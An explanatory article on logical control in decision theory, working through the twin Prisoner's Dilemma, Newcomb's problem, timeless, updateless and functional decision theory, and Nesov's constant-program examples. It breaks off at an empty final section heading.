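# Logical control in two-player games: determining another player's decision without being part of that player

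## Two-player games, prediction and the question of control

Logical control is an idea in decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. An agent's decision algorithm is the computation that takes its situation as input and returns an action. The agent has logical control over a fact when it settles that fact by deciding, because the fact follows logically from the algorithm's output. The agent need not physically influence the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai proposed the idea in 2009 while working out new theories of rational choice in online discussions, and Vladimir Nesov, a participant in those discussions, soon extended it. Its strangest application is to two-player games, where one player may settle the other player's move.

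Two computers sit in separate rooms, one on the left and one on the right, and cannot communicate. Each runs a deterministic program, whose output depends only on its code and input, and each program will print either "cooperate" or "defect". If the programs are identical and receive identical input, they print the same word. Nobody disputes this, or that someone in the left room can infer from the screen there what the right one shows. A stronger claim is disputed, which is that the left program, in working out what to print, determines what the right one prints and ought to choose with this in mind.

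### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The claim matters once each program's reward depends on both outputs. The standard game for studying this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first. The payoffs reflect everything a player cares about, so they already include any kindness towards the other player.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
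|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The argument for defecting is that it earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 6 and cooperating earns 5. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating, so a player can choose it without predicting the other's move. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing their own move alone.

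In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents play the same game once, running the same decision algorithm on the same input. They must make the same choice, so two of the four outcomes are impossible. Each agent gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which favors cooperation. Yet the dominance argument for defecting still stands, because neither agent affects the other and, whatever one chooses, the other appears to gain a point by defecting.

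### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers know this clash best from a puzzle about prediction that first appeared in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969). A being that later writers call Omega has a superb record of predicting people's choices. It offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only Box B. Omega has put $1,000,000 in Box B if it predicted that you would take only Box B, and has otherwise left it empty. Omega has already gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

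People who take only Box B tend to leave with $1 million, while people who take both boxes tend to leave with $1,000, which is a reason to take only Box B. The dominance argument supports taking both, because the million is already either there or not, and taking Box A as well adds $1,000 in either case.

Both camps agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. As Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains, they disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act:

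EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

An agent who follows evidential decision theory asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had done *a*. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, and count dollars as utility. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability that the outcome *would* come about if the agent did *a*:

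EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(a □→ o)

To work this out, the agent imagines the world as it is up to the moment of choice, changes the act but nothing earlier, and runs events forward. A standard pair of sentences shows how this differs from revising beliefs on new evidence. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is what one should conclude on learning that Oswald didn't do it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about how history would have gone, and it is probably false. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of Box B are fixed before the choice, so the causal agent gives the million the same probability *p* under both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

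Arbital, which argues for a third kind of theory, uses a case to show why ending up rich is not enough reason to side with the evidential agent. Suppose that a parasitic infection, toxoplasmosis, makes people fonder of cats, and that you are with a cat that a vet has declared free of the parasite. If you pet it, an observer will think you 10% more likely to be infected already. An evidential agent won't pet the cat, which is silly, since petting a healthy cat infects nobody. Most decision theorists call this managing the news, and many of them say the same of taking one box.

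A defender of logical control has to show more than a correlation. Arbital's recommendation is both to take one box and to pet the cat. The two cases are supposed to differ in where the correlation comes from, because Omega's prediction depends on what the chooser's algorithm outputs and the infection does not.

### Lewis: the two puzzles are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems differ only in inessential details, even though Newcomb's problem has one chooser and a predictor while the Prisoner's Dilemma has two choosers and no predictor. Lewis restates the dilemma with Newcomb's sums. Each prisoner may take a box containing $1,000. A prisoner who leaves the box gains nothing by doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. If both take their boxes, each gets $1,000. If both leave them, each gets $1,000,000. If only one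 takes a box, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs are in the same order as those in the table above.

From one prisoner's side, the problem has three parts. I can take a thousand or leave it. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects that. I get the million if and only if you, the other prisoner, leave your thousand. Newcomb's problem has the same first two parts, but in its third part I get the million if and only if somebody predicts that I leave my thousand.

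Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the Prisoner's Dilemma in stages. The prediction need not come before my choice, as long as my choice has no causal effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on the result of some process that could support one. The best process of this kind is simulation, which means putting a replica of me in a replica of my predicament and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, and the other prisoner is such a person.

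A fellow prisoner may be a poor replica of me, but Lewis shows that even a poor replica can predict me well enough to make declining the better choice by the evidential formula. Let A be my confidence that the process predicts me correctly given that I take the thousand, and B my confidence that it does so given that I decline. Declining is then worth B × $1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Declining is worth more when the average of A and B is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. It is higher for the payoffs in the table above, where defecting adds 1 to the defector's payoff and cooperating adds 5 to the other player's, so r is 1/5 and the threshold is 0.6. An evidential agent will cooperate if it is 70% sure that the other player will match its move,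 whichever move it makes.

Lewis thinks that people who leave the thousand when the predictor is good and people who cooperate when the partner is enough like them hold "one opinion in two guises", and that this opinion is wrong. Lewis takes the thousand and defects, however alike the two prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike, because each "would be ratted on or not regardless". In saying "would", Lewis holds the partner's choice fixed while varying one's own, even when the partner is a perfect replica. Anybody who believes in logical control thinks that if one had chosen differently, the replica would have too.

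Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem or even two Newcomb problems side by side. Other critics object that the choosers differ in what they know, because Newcomb's chooser has excellent evidence that the predictor is right, while a prisoner may know next to nothing about the person in the other cell. Lewis anticipated this objection. When the partner's reliability falls below the threshold, every theory recommends defecting, though Lewis would still allow the case to be called a Newcomb problem. The objection seems fair against ordinary prisoners, but it has little force against two identical programs, each of which is as reliable a predictor of the other as there could be.

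### Superrationality

The argument for cooperating with a player who reasons like oneself predates Lewis. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two agents who each know the other to be rational should be able to cooperate. They quote a later version by J. V. Howard, in which the row player reasons that the column player is just as rational and faces the same situation, so both will make the same choice, as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. The row player should then cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In 1985 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning "superrationality" and held that knowing the other player has similar mental abilities is enough to support it.

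The comparison with the students also exposes a weakness in superrational reasoning. Two good students agree because the sum has a right answer, which neither of them chooses. If the right answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma is "defect", two perfect reasoners will agree on that. Their similarity guarantees that they will make the same choice, but it doesn't show which choice that will be. The superrational player must also treat the shared answer as still open, to be decided by its own deliberation. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai later tried to turn that step into a theory.

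In practice, opponents are also seldom exact equals, and "similar" is too vague a word to justify risking five points. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore criticized players who can only imagine opponents reasoning as they do. He compared them to the "unlucky" bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. A rational player should be able to cope with other kinds of opponents and exploit the bad ones.

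### Players as programs

Binmore also suggested making the matter exact by modelling the players as computer programs that exchange source code before they play. In Binmore's version they exchange Gödel numbers, single numbers that each encode a whole program. Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, but others took up the set-up. LaVictoire and colleagues grant that full access to an opponent's code would be unusual even between artificial agents. They defend it as a limiting case because real players nearly always know something about each other, which the textbook game leaves out.

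A player who has the opponent's source code can check it instead of relying on a hunch that the two players are similar. A deterministic program has exactly one output for each input, so the code and the input together determine the opponent's move, even if nobody has worked it out yet.

One way to predict an opponent's decision is to run its code. A player that does this contains its opponent, in the sense that the opponent's computation takes place inside it. Newcomb's predictor might work this way, in which case the chooser's algorithm runs twice, once inside the predictor and once in front of the boxes. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, represents Newcomb's problem as two programs, one for the agent and one for the world. If the predictor works by simulation, the world program calls the agent program once for the prediction and once for the real choice.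 The twin Prisoner's Dilemma fits the same form, with one call for each player. If both players try to simulate each other, the left program runs the right one, which runs the left one, and so on, so neither ever produces an output.

A player can also reason about the other player's code without running it. Anyone can see what a program does if its only instruction is to print "defect". With a longer program, a mathematician may prove that it prints an even number without knowing which one. Suppose the player on the right looks for a proof that the player on the left cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. The right player studies the left player's code but runs no copy of it, and its output still depends on the left player's output. This relation between two computations is logical dependence, and it can hold because they are equivalent, because one simulates the other, or because one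 reasons about the other.

Nesov raised in passing the question of whether an agent can control something it is linked to only by reasoning, in a comment on a LessWrong post from 6 July 2010 that proposed a cryogenic grave. He had written that you can care about and control mathematical structures that have nothing to do with the real world and need not contain you in any form. A reader objected that this was a different sense of "control" from the one that applies to physical things, and Nesov was asked to elaborate. He replied that Yudkowsky's and Wei Dai's "logical control" was basically the same idea, and gave the example of two-player games, in which he said either player can control what the other decides "despite not literally sitting inside their head".

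A commenter in the same thread stated the doubt well. Whether you have an odd or even number of eyes open is a function of you, the commenter wrote, but it would be strange to say that you control it, because it is an abstraction. If a light came on whenever the number was odd, the commenter would be comfortable saying that you control the light. However, a wire or a sensor connects the light to your face. The screen in the right-hand room is as physical as the light, and what it shows may be just as strictly a function of what the left-hand program computes, but no wire or sensor connects the program to the screen.

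## How Yudkowsky and Wei Dai define logical control

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, built a theory of choice on the observation that two distant devices doing the same calculation show the same answer, even with no connection between them. For example, one pocket calculator on Mars and another on Venus might each be about to work out 123 × 456. You have examined both machines completely but have not done the calculation yourself. If someone then tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you can conclude that the Venus calculator shows 56,088 too, before any light could have crossed from one planet to the other.

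### The unknown result of a known computation

The inference requires no signal, because you can learn about a distant object without affecting it. It is puzzling that you still had something to learn.

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out rules for reasoning with these graphs, including one about common causes. Suppose a friend rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mars and Venus. If you open the Mars envelope and find a 4, you learn that the Venus envelope also holds a 4. But if you watched the die land, you learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. Knowing the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other, meaning that they are no longer correlated.

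You already know everything physical that the two calculators' displays have in common, including the state of each machine, so Pearl's rule implies that the displays should be uncorrelated for you. But they are still perfectly correlated. Yudkowsky infers that they share some factor you haven't observed, and the only candidate left is the result of the calculation. He therefore adds a node for "the result of 123 × 456" and draws an arrow from it to each display.

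Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a book-length version of the argument, uses bets to show what goes wrong without the extra node. The calculators are now in Outer Mongolia and on Neptune, and both compute 678 × 987. A reliable source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely. You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Neptunian display shows 669,168. But you would not pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because they can't both happen. A graph without the extra node treats the displays as independent, so it puts the chance of both at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and the value of the worthless ticket at $25.

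This part of the case is hard to dispute because it concerns what to believe about calculators. Yudkowsky points out that one can accept the graphs without accepting any particular decision rule. The node represents a gap in somebody's knowledge, and he does not think that the number 669,186 is a physical object acting on the displays. A reasoner who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need the node. For everyone else, it behaves much like an ordinary cause. If three calculators compute 123 × 456 and show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you will guess that the answer is 56,088 and that the third machine is faulty.

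The node has to stand for a computation with its inputs filled in. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose output depends on the number you give it, while "678 × 987" has exactly one output. For the same reason, the players in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma need the same input as well as the same decision algorithm.

### Choosing the output

An agent that is still deciding is in much the same position as someone looking at the calculators. It may know what computation it is running, but it doesn't yet know the result. An accurate graph of its situation therefore includes a node for that result, with an arrow to every physical system that runs the computation. The agent's own body is one such system, and a twin or a simulation inside a predictor may be another.

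Yudkowsky sums up timeless decision theory (TDT) in an instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The instruction covers every other copy and simulation of the computation as well. As a formula, the agent picks the action A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Here O is a possible outcome, U(O) is its utility, and Σ sums over all outcomes. P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Rest of universe" stands for what the agent knows about everything else, including the state in which its own deliberation began. The boxed arrow is the "would" of causal decision theory, so the P term is the probability that O would come about if this computation yielded A. The causal formula has the same form, but with the agent's physical act to the left of the arrow.

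"This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula itself describes. An agent can name its output without knowing what it is, just as you can write "123 × 456" without knowing the product, so the apparent circularity is not a problem.

Yudkowsky borrows Pearl's method, known as surgery, to work out what would happen. You pick a node, cut the arrows into it, and give it the value you want to consider. Then you follow the arrows out of it and recalculate only what they reach. Suppose you want to know what would happen if you wetted the pavement with a hose. You set the pavement node to "wet" and conclude that the pavement would be slippery. You don't conclude that it has rained, because you have cut the arrow from rain to pavement.

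In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent using causal decision theory compares its options by intervening on its own move in a causal model. Its move does not cause the twin's, so the agent holds the twin's move fixed and concludes that defecting is better whichever move the twin makes.

A timeless agent performs surgery on the node for the output of the computation that both players run. It first sets the node to "cooperate". Arrows lead from the node to both players, so both cooperate and the agent gets 5. Then it sets the node to "defect", so both defect and it gets 1. Since 5 is more than 1, the agent cooperates, and so does the other player. The payoffs of 6 and 0 require the players to make different moves, which no setting of a single node can produce.

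The arithmetic is easy, and the result depends entirely on the arrow that runs to the other player. Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* discusses Newcomb's problem, objected in the comments that drawing the arrow there might assume the answer instead of deriving it.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "logical control" comes from the same comment thread. A reader asked whether the theory could handle one of Drescher's examples, in which you raise your hand because you want the universe a billion years ago to have been such that you would raise it. Yudkowsky replied that it could.

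The state of the universe a billion years ago is fixed. A function could take this state as input and return "yes" if you will raise your hand a billion years later. As with the calculators, you could know the input perfectly without having computed the function's value. Computing it involves computing your decision, so the function returns "yes" if and only if you decide to raise your hand. If you prefer "yes", you will "exert logical control over the value of this fixed mathematical function". He added that a copy of you is embedded in the function.

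When you raise your hand, your decision determines a fact about the distant past, that it was the kind of past that leads to a raised hand, without changing anything in it. In this first version of logical control, the thing being controlled has to contain the agent's computation, a requirement Nesov soon dropped.

### Dai's version

Dai (2009) had already posted a scheme in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that reaches much the same conclusions without causal graphs, and Yudkowsky's post was partly a response to it. Dai later called this approach updateless decision theory (UDT).

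Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data. You have to return an output, Y. To choose it, you ask what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than some alternative Z. Answering "run S" wouldn't help, because the aim is to find out what S should be.

Some consequences come from programs that call S as a subroutine. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y where it would have received Z, and you can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these the computational consequences of Y. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a short program of this kind:

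```
def P():
    left = S(X)
    right = S(X)
    return payoff(left, right)
```

Both lines receive whatever S returns on X, so S should return "cooperate". In this scheme, the physical world is a program, or something like one, that calls S at certain points. An AI that cares about the world can therefore choose its output by looking at those calls.

Dai then considers a wider class of consequences, the logical ones. Suppose the right-hand player runs a different program, S′, which somebody else wrote in another language. S′ never calls S, but it always gives the same output as S for the same input. The choice of an output for S must then also affect what the right-hand player does. You can't discover this by searching the world program for calls to S, because you have to deduce that the two programs are equivalent.

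The relationship can also be partial. S′ might always return only the first bit of S's output. If that bit is a move and the rest of the output is a message, then S determines the other player's move but not its message. Or S′ might agree with S only on some inputs. Your choice then determines what S′ does when X is one of those inputs.

Usually you can't be certain what follows from what. Dai assumes that S has access to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow forms reasonable beliefs about the consequences of each output. S also has a list of the programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might run. Writing E1 for a possible history of P1, E2 for a possible history of P2, and so on, S returns the output Y that maximizes

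Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

P_Y is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to a set of histories, supposing that S returns Y. With an exact twin, P_cooperate assigns probability 1 to the history that pays 5, and P_defect assigns probability 1 to the history that pays 1. If the right-hand player instead runs S′, and you are only 90% sure that S′ will match S whichever move S makes, then cooperating is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, so cooperating is still better.

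The weak point is the unspecified subroutine. Dai lists uncertainty about logic and mathematics as an open problem and calls the use of expected utility a temporary placeholder. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Dai complained that others spoke too confidently about logical correlations between agents, when nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a mathematical statement like P = NP. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal theory of this either. He had taken "a few simple logical inferences and grafted them onto causal graphs". So in 2009 both schemes gave exact answers only for programs that were identical or easily proved equivalent. For programs more loosely related than that, someone had to supply the probabilities by judgment.

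### When a timeless agent defects

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky gave a rule for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma "in full generality", which is to cooperate if and only if choosing to cooperate makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. He rejected the idea that timeless agents cooperate with each other on principle.

How much control is enough to justify cooperating depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if your algorithm outputs "cooperate", and let *q* be the probability that it cooperates if your algorithm outputs "defect". With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 5*p* and defecting is worth 6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 5*q* + 1. Cooperating is better when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/5, which means your choice has to raise the chance of the other player's cooperation by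 more than 20 percentage points. This is Lewis's threshold of 0.6 in another form, except that the probabilities now come from surgery.

| Other player | *p* | *q* | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 100% | 0% | 5 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Twin or sure defector, equally likely | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Twin one time in ten, otherwise a sure defector | 10% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | Defect |
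| Mostly friendly, barely dependent on you | 70% | 60% | 3.5 | 4 | Defect |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | Defect |

Under this rule, a timeless agent cooperates only if the other player's move depends on its own, however friendly that player is. It therefore defects against a player who cooperates with everybody, and against a causal decision theorist, who defects whatever happens. It even defects against another timeless agent if that agent wrongly believes its opponent's move doesn't depend on its own. The mistaken agent will defect anyway, so cooperating with it gains nothing.

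The row with 2.5 and 1 comes from Dai's objection to the theory in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega runs a Prisoner's Dilemma among AIs that follow TDT, plus one AI that you submit, which follows causal decision theory. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to meet another TDT AI or yours, so it expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Your AI defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT AI, everyone would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. Dai took this to show that a TDT agent facing the game would want to turn itself into something else.

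Yudkowsky compared the winning entry to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Such a card will sometimes come out ahead in a crowd of cooperators, but that doesn't make it more rational than the players it beats. He also said that whoever sent in the card had predicted how the timeless agents would respond, which is itself timeless reasoning. This reply is partly convincing, but the winning entry still gets the extra point. Yudkowsky admitted that his theory did not fully settle whose decision comes first in the logical order.

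Yudkowsky and Dai also disagreed about how common dependence is. Dai imagined two people who each write an AI for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with neither able to see the other's code. He thought they should make their AIs defect, because the two programmers' minds are logically independent. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had just used a single argument to work out what both of them should do, and so could hardly call their decisions independent. In his view, the decisions are physically independent but logically "extremely dependent". By the rule above, they disagreed over whether one programmer's choice shifts the other's by more than 20 points, which neither offered a way to measure.

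### Intervening and conditioning

Both theories recommend cooperating with a twin, but they work out the consequences of an output differently. Yudkowsky intervenes on a node. In a comment on the TDT post, Dai described a procedure that takes a rule T for turning inputs into outputs, provisionally adopts "S is logically equivalent to T" as an axiom, and recalculates all the probabilities. Dai called Yudkowsky's theory a "causal" version of the idea and this procedure an "evidential" version, and asked what advantage the causal version's extra machinery offered.

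Its advantage is clearest against ordinary evidential decision theory. In Yudkowsky's counterpart to the case of the cat, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers have the gene. An agent who conditions on its act then expects an 81% chance of death if it chews and a 20% chance if it abstains, so it gives up gum and loses the protection. An agent who performs surgery holds the chance of having the gene fixed, because no arrow runs from its decision to its genes. If that chance is one half, chewing carries a 48.5% risk and abstaining a 55% risk, so the agent chews. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow does run from the agent's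 output to the prediction, so surgery gives the same figures as the evidential formula and the agent takes one box.

Dai's version doesn't obviously make the evidential agent's mistake about gum. The agent supposes a fact about what S returns, which is different from learning that it has reached for the gum. Someone replying to Dai's comment suggested that the causal and evidential approaches might not differ for an agent that never updates on its observations.

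The two approaches could still differ when S's output depends on another computation. Suppose S calls a weather-forecasting subroutine and recommends an umbrella when the forecast is rain. If you take "S returns *umbrella*" as an axiom and reason backward as well as forward, you may infer that the forecast is rain and then count the rain as a drawback of choosing the umbrella. Surgery prevents this by cutting the arrow from the forecast to the choice. In Dai's scheme, the mathematical intuition has to be good enough to avoid the error.

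### Acts and policies

The other difference is how the agent uses its observations. A timeless agent in the 2009 version takes what it has seen as given and then chooses the best act, whereas Dai's agent never discards the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out.

Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You start with $100 and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this gives tails no weight and keeps the money. Dai's S still weighs both runs of the world program, and what it returns on the input "heads" affects both. If Omega predicts reliably, paying leaves S with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so S pays. Yudkowsky acknowledged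 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Dai and Nesov might have solved a problem that TDT had left open.

The formula in *Towards a New Decision Theory* still picks one output for one input. In a later comment, Dai scores whole policies, which are complete rules that assign an output to every input. Suppose two copies of an agent each print "cooperate" or "defect", after one reads the label L and the other reads R. Each gets 10 points if they print different words and nothing if they print the same word. If each copy considers only its own label, neither has a reason to prefer either word. A copy that considers policies can pick the policy of printing "cooperate" on L and "defect" on R. The other copy runs the same algorithm and picks the same policy, so they print different words and each gets 10 points.

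Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post used the example of a perfect simulation of your mind aboard a spaceship to show how private information limits logical control. You can control what the simulation does as long as you both receive the same observations, because you are then running the same computation. Once you see something it doesn't, you can't use that knowledge, or anything you conclude from it, to control what happens on the ship. You can get around this by choosing a policy, since both copies can choose the whole policy from the information they share and then each follow the part that applies to its own observations. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have the same input, so choosing an act and choosing a policy lead to the same decision.

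### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) restated the idea for an academic audience in *Functional Decision Theory*. They name Dai (2009) and Yudkowsky (2010) among several earlier writers with similar ideas. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. Their agent thinks that it and its twin are following the same course of reasoning, so it asks how "this very course of reasoning should conclude". If it concludes in favor of cooperating, both cooperate, which is better for the agent than if both defect.

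They call the underlying relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no shared history. In the terms used here, subjunctive dependence covers both logical dependence and ordinary causal dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something different if the output had been different. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

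The FDT agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, and "do" is Pearl's surgery. P represents the agent's probabilities, G is its graph of what depends on what, and x is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the theory's own output on those inputs. The formula is close to the 2009 one, except that the node's name now includes the observations. When an FDT agent observes something new, it performs its surgery on a different node, whereas a causal agent updates its probabilities.

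A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what this changes. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take it to the city only if it is going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, a causal or evidential agent would reason that it is already safe and keep the money. The driver can tell this in advance, so she leaves both of them behind. The FDT agent considers what its function returns on the input "safe in the city". If the function returned "refuse", the driver would probably have foreseen it and driven off, so the agent pays. The equation thus brings Yudkowsky's theory closer to Dai's, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version chooses whole policies.

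They also considered an evidential version, which conditions on the function's output and needs no surgery. They set it aside because nobody had defined what it means to condition on a false logical statement, and any statement that the function returns something other than its actual output is false.

Later works also take up the idea. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defense of causal decision theory, describes FDT as choosing what your decision function should output while remembering that the same function may be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which covers learning among several AI agents, uses the twin Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate agents that expect similar agents to behave similarly in similar situations. Its agents form beliefs linking their own behavior to others' and then plan their best response, which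 is closer to Dai's conditional reasoning than to surgery.

FDT takes the graph G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. The graph for identical twins is easy to draw, with one node and two arrows. In 2009 Yudkowsky had already listed cases where he didn't know how to draw the graph, including computations that reason abstractly about other computations without simulating them exactly.

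## Controlling a player who contains no copy of you

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, posted in September 2010, does not use a graph. The agent has the source code of its world and must work out for itself how the world's result depends on its decision.

Control problems usually specify how the outcome depends on a control variable. A shopkeeper who knows profit as a function of price, for example, only needs to find the best value of the control variable, price. Nesov's worlds and agent are all constant programs, which take no input, so each has a single output that its code completely determines. The worlds therefore have no control variables.

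### Newcomb's problem as a program

In the code below, agent() returns 1 to take only Box B and 2 to take both boxes. The function world() returns the agent's payout.

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box_b if agent() == 1 else box_a + box_b
```

The program calls agent() once for Omega's prediction and once for the choice itself. These two calls don't work well as the control variable, because agent() is a constant program and you could replace each call with its code. The resulting program would have the same output, but no single part of it would represent the choice.

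The calls also stop being a reliable guide if the predictor uses a different program:

```
def world2():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    return box_b if agent() == 1 else box_a + box_b
```

Here agent2() computes the same answer as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. An agent that searches world2() for its own name or code finds itself only in the last line, so it treats the contents of Box B as beyond its control, as a causal decision theorist would. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever agent2() returns, so the agent returns 2. But then agent2() also returns 2, Box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

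Nesov calls this mistake explicit dependence bias. The agent gives special weight to one dependence because the statement of the problem displays it, and neglects another that matters just as much. A helpful-looking statement can make the bias worse. Nesov's third version, world3(action), has the agent's choice as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
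    return box_b if action == 1 else box_a + box_b
```

This is the same problem as world2(), except that there is now a variable labelled "action". Nesov's remedy is to substitute agent() for that parameter, ignore where the substitution was made, and work out all the dependences from scratch. This avoids the easy mistake of varying only "action" and holding everything else fixed.

In a discussion the month before, Nesov had replaced the remaining call as well. One program fills the box, a second makes the choice, and the agent knows its own code in a third form. The world program then doesn't contain the agent at all. If the agent can prove that all three programs are equivalent, it decides as it did before.

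Nesov named this ambient control, because the agent influences its world from no particular location. He writes that "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of its work is to find out how it exerts control. He credits Dai with the first scheme of this kind, though Dai left the inferences to the unspecified mathematical intuition. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that a graphical version of UDT needs a node for the agent's decision algorithm. Nesov's agent needs no such node, but it still needs a way to make the inferences.

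### How an agent can decide a fixed result

If world2() takes no input, its output is already determined, so the agent seems to have nothing left to decide.

Nesov replies that an output can be determined even if the agent can't derive it, much as the calculators' answer was determined before you worked it out. The agent knows some logical truths and can derive others, but it may run out of time before it derives the output of world2().

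One statement that the agent usually can't derive is "agent() == 1", which is unusual because the agent can make it true by returning 1. The agent can therefore work out that if agent() returns 1, then agent2() returns 1, so Box B contains $1 million and world2() returns 1,000,000. By determining its own output, the agent also determines the world's output. The code of world2() took the real decision into account all along, so the world's output doesn't change when the agent decides. The agent just didn't know what that decision was.

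For this to work, the agent must not know its decision in advance. Suppose it proves halfway through deliberating that it will return 2. Then "agent() == 1" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. The agent could then prove that if agent() returns 1, world2() returns a trillion. It would return 1 to get the trillion, contradicting its proof that it would return 2. As a commenter under Nesov's post pointed out, an agent like this can't prove what it will do while it still has time to extend the proof and act on the result, though an outsider who understands the agent better might be able to.

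Nesov doesn't see an agent's ignorance of its own decision as a handicap. The decision depends on what the agent discovers about consequences, so the agent can hardly know it beforehand.

### Slepnev's proof-search agent

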